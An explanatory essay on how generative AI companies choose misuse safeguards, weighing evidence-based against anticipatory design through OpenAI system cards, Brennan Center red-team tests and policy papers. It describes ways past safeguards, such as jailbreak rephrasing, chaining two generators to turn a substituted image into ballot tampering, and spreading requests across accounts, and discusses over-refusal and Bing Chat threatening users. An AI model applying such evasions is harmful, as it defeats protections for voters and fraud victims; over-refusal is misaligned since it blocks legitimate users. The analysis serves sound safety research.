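# Evidence-based and anticipatory design of safeguards against generative AI misuse

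## How generators are protected, and what guides the choice of safeguards

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. The companies that run them build in safeguards to prevent, detect or limit misuse. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm or to help with it, so it excludes accidents and malfunctions. A company can base its safeguards mainly on documented misuse (evidence-based design) or mainly on misuse that testers and forecasters expect (anticipatory design). The two approaches can lead to different safeguards for the same product.

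A company about to release an image generator must decide whether to block pictures of politicians. A realistic picture of a candidate stuffing a ballot box could mislead voters. But people also want pictures of politicians for satire, and politicians want them too. Andrew Cuomo opened his 2025 general election campaign in New York with an advertisement that used AI to show him operating a subway train and washing windows high above the ground, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

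In 2023, OpenAI decided to block images of public figures in its generator DALL·E 3. During a trial, users' requests had produced about 3,500 such images, under 2.6 percent of the total, and the generator sometimes drew a real celebrity when the prompt asked only for "a famous pop-star". The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which OpenAI released with the generator to document testing and safeguards, lists the countermeasures: refusals, a longer list of blocked names, automatic rewriting of prompts to remove names, and a check of the finished image. In a test with 500 artificial prompts requesting public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5 percent to zero after these changes.

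Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI launched a model that could produce photorealistic images and transform uploaded ones, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). CJR reported that OpenAI loosened its restrictions with the launch and left it to public figures to opt out by filling in a form. That October, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to depict fifteen well-known people at a protest. xAI's Grok depicted all of them, Meta's generator refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. OpenAI's video app, Sora, was highly restricted. Safeguards thus differed between companies with similar products, and even between two products from the same company.

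### The layers of protection

Blocking politicians is not a single switch. Developers stack several safeguards, which act at different moments and respond to different things.

The earliest safeguard acts on the training data, the pictures and text from which a model learns. Developers use automated filters to remove material they do not want the model to learn. A filter can target subject matter, such as graphic violence or hate symbols, but not particular users or purposes, because nobody is using the model yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led body, also notes that much scientific knowledge is useful for both vaccine research and weapons, and that a model can combine pieces that each looked harmless into a dangerous ability. Broad filters also remove material unintentionally. OpenAI found that images of women made up a disproportionate share of what its filter for sexual imagery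 removed, which biased the model against generating images of women. For DALL·E 3, it relaxed the broad filter and added narrower ones. A filter that removed politicians' faces would presumably also remove many news photographs.

The next layer is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. They can tune this training to particular kinds of request, and can also teach the model to respond to a harmful request with a harmless picture instead of refusing. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts that the company wrote to provoke policy violations. In the standard mode, 22.0 percent of the generated images broke the rules before any later check, compared with 6.7 percent in a slower "thinking" mode that OpenAI had trained to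 make such substitutions.

Refusal training does not remove the underlying ability. Users get around it with "jailbreaks", prompts that rephrase a forbidden request or break it into steps, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Substitution can also be undone with a second generator. Abdiaziz Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, asked the generator Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it produced one with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

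Classifiers are models, separate from the generator, that label prompts, outputs or accounts as harmful or acceptable. A prompt classifier runs before the generator starts, and an output classifier runs on the result. Developers use both because each misses some harmful content. For example, a prompt for "red liquid" can pass the prompt classifier and produce a picture of blood, which only the output classifier can catch. In the standard-mode test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 685 of 3,112 images violated policy. The prompt layer flagged 77.2 percent of those and the image layer flagged 87.3 percent. Together they flagged 96.1 percent and missed 27 images.

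The classifier layer is the most adjustable. A classifier typically gives a score, and the developer can tighten or loosen the rule by changing the score above which the system blocks, without rebuilding the generator. The rule can also be narrow, for instance blocking realistic scenes of election fraud but allowing cartoons of them. But a classifier that examines one picture has no information about how the picture will be used, and a patient user can spread a forbidden task over several innocent-looking requests or several accounts.

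Account monitoring is meant to deal with that. The developer looks for patterns over time, sends doubtful cases to human reviewers and suspends offenders. Monitoring can be tuned to behaviour, types of user or periods such as the weeks before an election. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Each article might have looked harmless on its own. But monitoring often acts after the first harm, human review is slow, and reviewers may read private conversations. Monitoring also doesn't work for models that people download and run on their own machines, because the developer has no logs.

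Finally, a developer can restrict access. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, it admitted users by limited invitation, barred all video uploads and restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. Developers can also vary access by user and by feature. For example, a verified medical researcher might receive a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Access rules cannot guarantee that a trusted user won't misuse the system, and they exclude people who have a good reason to use it but cannot or do not want to prove who they are.

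*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups current practice in much the same way and adds evaluation before release. Evaluation helps a developer decide how strict the other layers should be, though it blocks nothing by itself. The developer can still make those layers too strict or too lenient.

### Two kinds of error

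A safeguard can err by allowing real misuse or by blocking legitimate use. The second error is called over-refusal when a system refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a chatbot declines an ordinary medical question. For any given classifier, a stricter threshold allows less misuse but blocks more legitimate use.

OpenAI's figures for the DALL·E 3 classifier that screens out sexual images illustrate the trade-off between catching prohibited images and wrongly flagging acceptable ones. On one test set, the first version caught 88.9 percent of the images it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 22.3 percent of the acceptable ones. After OpenAI's engineers adjusted the training and cleaned up the data, the classifier caught 88.1 percent and wrongly flagged 10.4 percent. Better engineering halved the false alarms with almost no loss in detection, though it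 did not eliminate the trade-off.

Which error matters more depends heavily on how common the misuse is. Suppose, for illustration, that the improved classifier had the same error rates in everyday use, and that one image in a hundred broke the rule. Out of 100,000 images, 1,000 would be violations, of which the classifier would stop 881 and miss 119. It would also block 10,296 of the 99,000 acceptable images, nearly twelve for every violation stopped. If half of all images broke the rule, it would stop 44,050 violations and wrongly block 5,200 images. A sensible company might well switch on the same classifier in the second case but not in the first. Test results like those above cannot settle which error matters more in everyday use, because developers write the test prompts to provoke violations. OpenAI warns that its numbers do not represent ordinary traffic.

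People also disagree about what counts as an error. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, for the main model, 0.35 percent of hostile prompts on political subjects led to a violating image that would have reached the user. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the Brennan Center's tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Yet within a week, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced images relaying falsehoods about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. These results need not contradict each other, because an image can relay a falsehood without breaking the developer's rules. OpenAI counted breaches of its own policy,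 the Brennan Center asked for scenes of fraud, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested false claims about candidates.

### Three kinds of evidence

Designers learn about misuse mainly from records of incidents and from red-teaming. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, while a hazard is an event or condition that could have led to harm but has not, or not yet. It is a hazard if a generator will produce a convincing fake memo from a government department, and an incident if someone circulates the memo and voters stay home because of it. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful things a system can be made to do. The Brennan Center's tests were red-teaming by outsiders, and they revealed hazards.

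*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry, who was at OpenAI, puts these sources in order. It sets out three stages for judging how likely bad actors are to use a given system, X, for a given malicious purpose, Y. The first, plausibility, is whether X can do Y at all, even once. The second, performance, is how well X does Y compared with other means. The third, observed use, is whether anyone does Y with X in practice. Someone has to think of Y first, for example by consulting experts or studying the misuse of earlier technologies, so the framework doesn't cover misuse that nobody has thought of.

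In one type of fraud, for example, a criminal clones the voice of someone's daughter, phones the parent and asks for money. A company that has built a speech generator might want to know how worried to be about this fraud.

At the plausibility stage, a red team takes a recording of a consenting colleague and tries to make the generator plead for money in that voice. One success is enough to show that the misuse is plausible. The company can run this test before release, when no member of the public is at risk. A failure is harder to interpret, because the generator may be unable to clone voices, or the testers may have used too short a recording or the wrong prompt. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, under which testers may treat the misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that extra training or better tools might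 let it succeed.

A voice generator's usefulness to a criminal depends on how many attempts in a hundred sound right, how long a recording it needs, and what each call costs. Most important is whether it works better than what fraudsters already have, such as a human impostor on a bad line or a rival cloning tool. This comparison shows the marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, which is easy to overlook. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the exercise had not compared chatbots with an ordinary search engine, and follow-up studies that did measure the difference had less clear-cut results.

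Researchers could test the speech generator by playing real and cloned voices to volunteers and counting how often they confuse the two, but they could not ethically try cloned calls on unsuspecting parents. A bank might add cloned calls to a fraud drill it had already planned for its staff, as Goldstein and Sastry propose for phishing emails, although staff in a drill may not react as frightened parents would. None of these experiments would show the company whether criminals will use the generator.

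Evidence of observed use has to come from the company's own monitoring, journalists who interview fraudsters or read their forums, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry would have investigators ask what the generator is used for, who uses it and how often. Fraudsters might ignore the cloning feature and use the generator to give a call centre a reassuring local accent. The callers might be organised gangs or estranged relatives, and there might be one case or thousands. As an example of such a surprise, Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would let the Soviets into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide.

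Observed use is the only direct evidence of the three, but it is incomplete. A parent who has lost money to a scam may never learn that the voice was synthetic, let alone which company's product made it. If undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, collecting more detected cases may worsen the bias. No observed misuse of this year's generator also does not guarantee the same for next year's, which may be cheaper or more convincing.

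### Which stage should trigger a safeguard

Most people on both sides would keep all of this evidence, but they disagree about which stage should trigger a safeguard. Anticipatory designers will act on plausibility, either alone or combined with strong performance, while evidence-based designers want to see observed use before they restrict much. Trust and safety, the profession that deals with abuse on online services, traditionally took the evidence-based approach, removing content after users had flagged it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards building safety into a system's design from the start. Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage, which is reasonable but does not tell a company what to do when evidence from different stages conflicts.

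The different kinds of evidence conflicted in 2023, when OpenAI was deciding whether DALL·E 3 should generate images of politicians. Red-teamers had shown that misuse was plausible by obtaining realistic images of invented political events and getting around the block on names by hinting at who they meant. The model's performance was mixed, and the testers judged other software more effective for forging official documents. OpenAI had also seen no evidence over the previous year of large-scale misuse of the earlier model, DALL·E 2, for misinformation or disinformation. It still blocked images of public figures, but the decision was not purely anticipatory, because OpenAI also cited a recent rise in such AI-generated images across the industry and the accompanying worries about disinformation and consent.

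## The case for designing around documented misuse

Much of the case for starting from documented misuse comes from OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, a text generator that it opened to outside developers in June 2020. By then OpenAI had been researching the abuse of such systems for about two years, especially influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It aimed its customer guidelines and detection tools at the misuses it had predicted from this research, such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malware.

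OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some generated spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses at all, and had foreseen others without expecting them to be so common. It admits that it was slow to deal with some misuse on which it had no clear policy. A wrong forecast can cause such delays because a company has a limited number of reviewers, and if they are looking for propaganda, they may miss spam for fake cures.

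OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's output shows how a reasonable prediction can go wrong. People had written long misleading texts by hand in earlier influence operations, so OpenAI concluded that a machine able to write them was a threat. It capped the length of outputs for everyone, including people with an honest use for long texts. OpenAI later ran a pilot study with a few customers to find out when it could safely allow longer texts. In the study, length limits had little effect on how often users broke its policies. OpenAI came to believe that short texts could be the greater risk, because they can amplify misleading content or draw more people to it. For example, a propagandist might gain more from posting a hundred brief comments under a false story than from using a machine to write the story itself.

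The pilot is good evidence against the cap, but its customers knew that OpenAI was watching, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how determined propagandists would act. The study also counted policy violations rather than misled readers. OpenAI's new view about short texts was itself a prediction, though one informed by experience. OpenAI also did not break down the hundreds of actors by type, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the misuse was medical spam and how much was political. Competent influence operations are presumably harder to detect than medical spam.

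OpenAI also found that the prompts in academic test sets often differed in style from those of real users, and that the sets omitted kinds of output, such as erotic content, that the company had found to be correlated with misuse. It began to build its own classifiers and measures. For designers who favour designing around documented misuse, the main lesson of GPT-3 is that experts who had thought hard about the problem still misjudged which abuses would be common.

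### OpenAI's image policy of 2025

Three years later OpenAI used a similar argument to loosen its rules. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the policy for its new image generator in a personal essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

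Jang's reasons concern the benefits that restrictions can prevent. Staff at an AI company cannot foresee everything people will want to make, and each launch had surprised them. They also tend to weigh everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. Jang says her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether anyone needs better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She thinks that question undervalues small moments of humour and connection. The benefits that a refusal prevents are also easy to overlook because nobody sees the picture that would have been made.

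Jang applied this reasoning to four kinds of image. The treatment of public figures changed most. OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3's block on images of them with an opt-out because it did not want its staff to decide who was important enough to protect. It hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

On offensive content, staff asked whether their discomfort reflected a risk of harm or only their own preferences. The model had previously refused requests to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. Under the formal policy, hate symbols such as swastikas also became permissible in critical, educational or neutral contexts, provided that the image did not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda.

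Even the best-known defence of a permissive policy included some precautions. Jang wrote that OpenAI had "decided to play it safe" with minors. At launch, the company did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children, and it tuned a classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting in advance that this would cause some mistakes. In OpenAI's test, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the images it labelled as such showed something else, such as a young-looking adult. OpenAI also barred the generator from imitating living artists' styles until the company knew more about how creative people used it.

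Jang's essay argues more from principle than from evidence. She gives examples of refusals that look foolish in hindsight, but no figures for the harm the old rules had prevented or the benefits they had blocked. OpenAI may also have had other motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from xAI, whose generator had almost no restrictions, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". Those motives would not make Jang's argument wrong, but they do make the policy change poor evidence that the earlier restrictions were unnecessary.

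OpenAI's testing has since moved in the same direction. In April 2026, OpenAI said it now assessed the risk of harmful results rather than simply matching images against a list of forbidden categories. By September, it was also drawing on how harms had appeared in its live products.

### The argument against speculative estimates

Jang complains that restrictions do more harm than their designers notice. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, question the predictions used to justify them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss human extinction caused by AI, a far larger danger than fake pictures. They identify three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that the probability of extinction is, say, 10 percent.

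A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no useful reference class because nothing like it has happened. A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how an asteroid's size relates to the frequency of impact. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 percent. The AI expert at the 75th percentile put it at 12 percent, at least a hundred times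 the estimate of the forecasting expert at the 25th percentile.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't use track records to decide which forecasters to trust on rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every smaller risk, possibly by a factor of thousands. The two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and on those events their scores barely differ. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, the first forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0001. Scores vary by chance with a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the uncertainty in the average is roughly √(0.1/N). That uncertainty becomes clearly smaller than the advantage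 only after on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

A community of forecasters could therefore overestimate rare disasters indefinitely without anyone being able to prove it from their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this has happened. They argue that many AI researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

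They also argue that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to those who would lose from the ban, and citing a number without a method behind it does not provide one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines a speculative risk as one whose true value may be zero, where further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will occur. They apply the label mainly to catastrophe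 caused by an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that speculative risks can be separated out and given a lower priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse doesn't depend on forecasting. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketing request from one for phishing, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy. Training the model to refuse would therefore block marketers too, while letting it comply would help fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be email filters, browsers that warn of malicious sites, and staff training. They still consider safeguards in the model itself useful because these can at least slow down casual offenders.

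### What counts as evidence

Narayanan also co-wrote an article on evidence-based AI policy with nineteen other researchers, published in *Science* in July 2025. They take a broad view of evidence, noting that health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory, including macroeconomic forecasts. They ask that evidence on AI be credible and useful for action, and they recommend attention to marginal risk, but they do not ask governments to wait for incidents.

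Most of the group's proposals would produce more evidence. Developers would test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders, and tell the public more about their safety practices. Governments would monitor harm after release, for example through databases of adverse events, and protect independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to measure how easily its model can be misused. The group also recommends stronger defences outside AI, such as checks by vendors of biological materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they had used a chatbot.

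Pre-release tests are evidence in this sense, but they are not documented misuse. A company could therefore follow the group's advice in full and still block something nobody has yet done. People who cite "evidence-based policy" against every precaution are asking for a narrower kind of evidence than these researchers proposed. The *Science* group warns against using the phrase this way. Tobacco companies relied on inconclusive studies to delay action on smoking, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their internal reports anticipated severe harm.

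### Three claims that need separate tests

Advocates of evidence-based design tend to treat three claims as one: that documented harms should take priority, that predictions are unreliable, and that restrictions need justification. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

It makes sense to address documented harms first, because they have real victims and a company can check whether a safeguard reduces them. OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 also suggests what happens when a company starts with anticipated harms instead. But a ranking based on recorded misuse can be wrong if the record is incomplete or biased. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that little is known about how malicious actors really use AI, and that incident databases built from news reports inherit the biases of news. Successful safeguards distort the record further, because a company that blocks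 a misuse effectively will see few incidents and might wrongly conclude that it can remove the block. Frequency is also a poor guide to severity. If a company faced thousands of spam campaigns and one serious attempt at mass murder, the spam would dominate its statistics.

The claim that predictions are unreliable is well supported for human extinction but much weaker for ordinary misuse. Fraud, spam and propaganda all existed before generative AI, so forecasters have reference classes for them. Errors about common events also become apparent quickly. If a forecaster keeps giving a 30 percent chance to events that happen 10 percent of the time, a few dozen forecasts with recorded outcomes would usually be enough to show that a rival who says 10 percent is better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for a similar reason. They object to using extinction forecasts in public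 policy, but say that these may still help companies and other private decision-makers.

OpenAI's mistake with GPT-3 fits this more moderate reading. The threat it anticipated was real, and political operatives did later misuse its products, as the Iranian case of 2026 shows. But the company misjudged the relative importance of different misuses and the form that political misuse would take. That is a good reason to distrust a safeguard as specific as a cap on length, though a much weaker reason to ignore the threat.

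Unreliable predictions also do not favour permissiveness by themselves. A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that only those who want to limit other people's freedom must justify their estimates. The argument from unreliability therefore supports a recommendation only when combined with the third claim, that restrictions require justification.

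That third claim is the hardest to dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor defend it as a principle for governments, and it applies less clearly to companies. A company that declines to draw a politician isn't exercising state power, and its users can often go to a competitor. The company still needs a reason, because over-refusal blocks legitimate uses, but that reason need not be a documented incident. A convincing test, a grave potential harm and a small loss to legitimate users could together be enough. OpenAI's ban on editing photographs of children can be defended this way, without a count of past abuses.

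In their more recent *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does. The justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive alternative exists, or if the burden falls on people who are not responsible for the harm. One of their examples is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

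### The objection that somebody must be harmed first

If a company waits for documented misuse before designing safeguards, someone has to be harmed first. Soon after OpenAI released its video app Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter, Bernice King, called demeaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI suspended depictions of him by mid-October and said the representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same. The company could have foreseen the problem without sophisticated forecasting. Its remedy also relied on the injured party to complain, and most families have much less influence over a technology company than Bernice King, a lawyer who runs a well-known institution.

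Those who favour designing around documented misuse have several replies. One is that companies can keep the first harm small. OpenAI began GPT-3 as a private beta, limited how much each customer could generate and tested risky uses with a few customers before allowing them generally. This was an early form of iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and revises safeguards along the way. Jang likewise treats later corrections as part of the plan, not a sign of failure. This reply is persuasive if the company notices the harm quickly and can undo most of it. Iterative deployment did little to help the King family, because OpenAI had released the app without the relevant safeguard.

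Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a society can prepare for harm without restricting what people may do with AI, an approach they call resilience. Hospitals and schools can repair their computer systems before criminals attack them, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders more carefully. These measures are anticipatory, but they remain useful even if the predicted attack never comes. They concede that the transition will not be smooth by default, that AI might for a time favour attackers over defenders, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of preparation. A company deciding what to release next month cannot assume that hospitals will have fixed their systems by then.

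Neither reply works well when the harm would be both enormous and irreversible, and OpenAI does not rely on them in such cases. In April 2026, a bioweapons expert examined images that the company's testers had generated with ChatGPT Images 2.0 and found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded by checking every request and image against a special biological safety policy. When it tested the successor model in September, the model did not reach the company's threshold for high biological risk, but OpenAI kept the checks as a precaution.

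## The case for acting before misuse is documented

OpenAI added biological checks to its image generator without waiting for a poisoning, and few people would have wanted it to wait. Whether a company should also act early against fraud, propaganda or fake nudes depends partly on how well the harm would be documented if it waited.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that AI researchers and companies produce some kinds of evidence much more readily than others, so anyone who acts only on the evidence at hand will keep missing the same kinds of risk. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they were replying to politicians and investors who had opposed AI laws for lack of it, and they wrote mainly about governments. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models,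 saying there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

### How the evidence gets skewed

Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that helped people browse the web. It occasionally threatened users. Nobody came to harm and Microsoft patched the problem, but the company never published an account of the decisions that led to it. This was a malfunction rather than misuse, but a company that finds fraudsters using its voice generator has much the same reason not to disclose it.

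Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. Subtler prejudice in how models describe people is harder to detect and has persisted. With misuse, testers can quickly count how many fake pictures of ballot stuffing a generator will produce, but it is harder to measure how much such pictures reduce trust in elections.

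Past experience also does not include failures that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings, and it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each launch would still survive nine launches about 39 percent of the time.

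Casper and colleagues also worry about who does the research. Most AI researchers are English-speaking men, and a handful of countries produce most of the technology, so the field may overlook harms that involve, for example, caste or religious conflict in India. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, whom they cite, examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethics. Companies that regulation would affect also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

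Casper and colleagues describe these biases as mostly hiding harm. Other biases can exaggerate it, and the MIT exercise on pandemic pathogens may have done so. An incomplete record is a good reason to look harder for harm, but a company can't use it to determine which unrecorded harm to guard against.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues would start with rules that require developers to look for risks. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but that it makes labeling more urgent because labels supply some of the missing information.

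Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures, none tied to a particular risk. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers of the most advanced models would register them, assess their risks, have an outsider assess them too, and report on how people use the models after release. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who expose violations. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute.

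Another measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper allowed this. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, since an email in which an engineer raises a concern can help lose a lawsuit years later. A company that follows this advice leaves the least evidence about the dangers that worry it most. If every developer had to keep such documents, a careless one would compare poorly with its peers.

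Some critics complain that these measures are burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to the most demanding parts. This reply is less reassuring for small developers, and it doesn't address users' privacy. Other critics fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it could do so only by persuading people, which is hard to object to on the grounds that policy should follow evidence.

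For a company that runs a generator, the equivalent of a process rule is to keep logs, watch for abuse and invite outside testers before anything has gone wrong. A block on pictures of politicians is a substantive rule, so Casper and colleagues give OpenAI strong reasons to monitor from the first day but not much reason to block politicians. The *Science* group's position is close to theirs, and its proposals overlap heavily with the fifteen measures. Casper and colleagues had nevertheless criticized an earlier article by seventeen of the group's twenty researchers, saying that its milestones were too vague and that five of the seventeen had not disclosed their industry affiliations.

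### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the people who ask for more evidence, because tobacco and oil companies made the same request for decades. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from testimony on smoking in 1965, which from a 1990 article against climate action, and which from Lofgren's letter. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But honest sceptics and lobbyists often use the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the motives of either.

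*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, gives a detailed and instructive history of tobacco regulation. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette makers confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing the uncertainty. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". The first US regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. In 1998, after long litigation, the four largest companies accepted a settlement that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

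Oil companies were warned about climate change before much of the damage had occurred. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

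Researchers had documented the harm from smoking by 1954, and the industry was disputing their findings, so smoking is a poor example of acting before harm is documented. It shows what can happen when the party with the most to lose has a large say in how much evidence is enough. A comparable case would be an AI developer that found widespread fraud in its logs and kept calling for further study.

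Climate change is a closer parallel to generative AI misuse than smoking is, but the oil companies' climate models rested on physics. Misuse of a voice generator depends on what criminals choose to do, and even an informed guess about that can easily fail, as OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's texts shows. Cigarettes also harm people who use them as intended, whereas cloned-voice fraud requires a criminal to misuse the product. A bank may know more about this fraud than the company whose product made the voice.

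Some commenters on a draft of the California report objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were, since they publish safety reports and invite red-teaming. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share those industries' motives, and say only time will show whether they live up to their declarations. A more basic problem is that the tobacco and oil histories come from a short list of warnings that proved right, so they can't show how often early warnings are correct. The US government's fears about encryption also sounded responsible at the time, but they were misjudged.

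The imbalance of information does carry over. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and they can gain influence without hiding anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that industry had disproportionate influence and that policy discussions began only after AI was widely used.

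### Predictions as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues count comparisons with past cases, computer modelling, simulation and adversarial testing such as red-teaming as evidence, as well as observed harm. For example, they say nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Medicine can often require randomised trials because its science is stronger than the science of evaluating AI, which is still immature.

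The example works because physicists understand the weapon very well and the prediction is about what it can do. A red team can similarly show what a voice generator can do, but not whether criminals will use it. Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which would rule out many alarming demonstrations as evidence.

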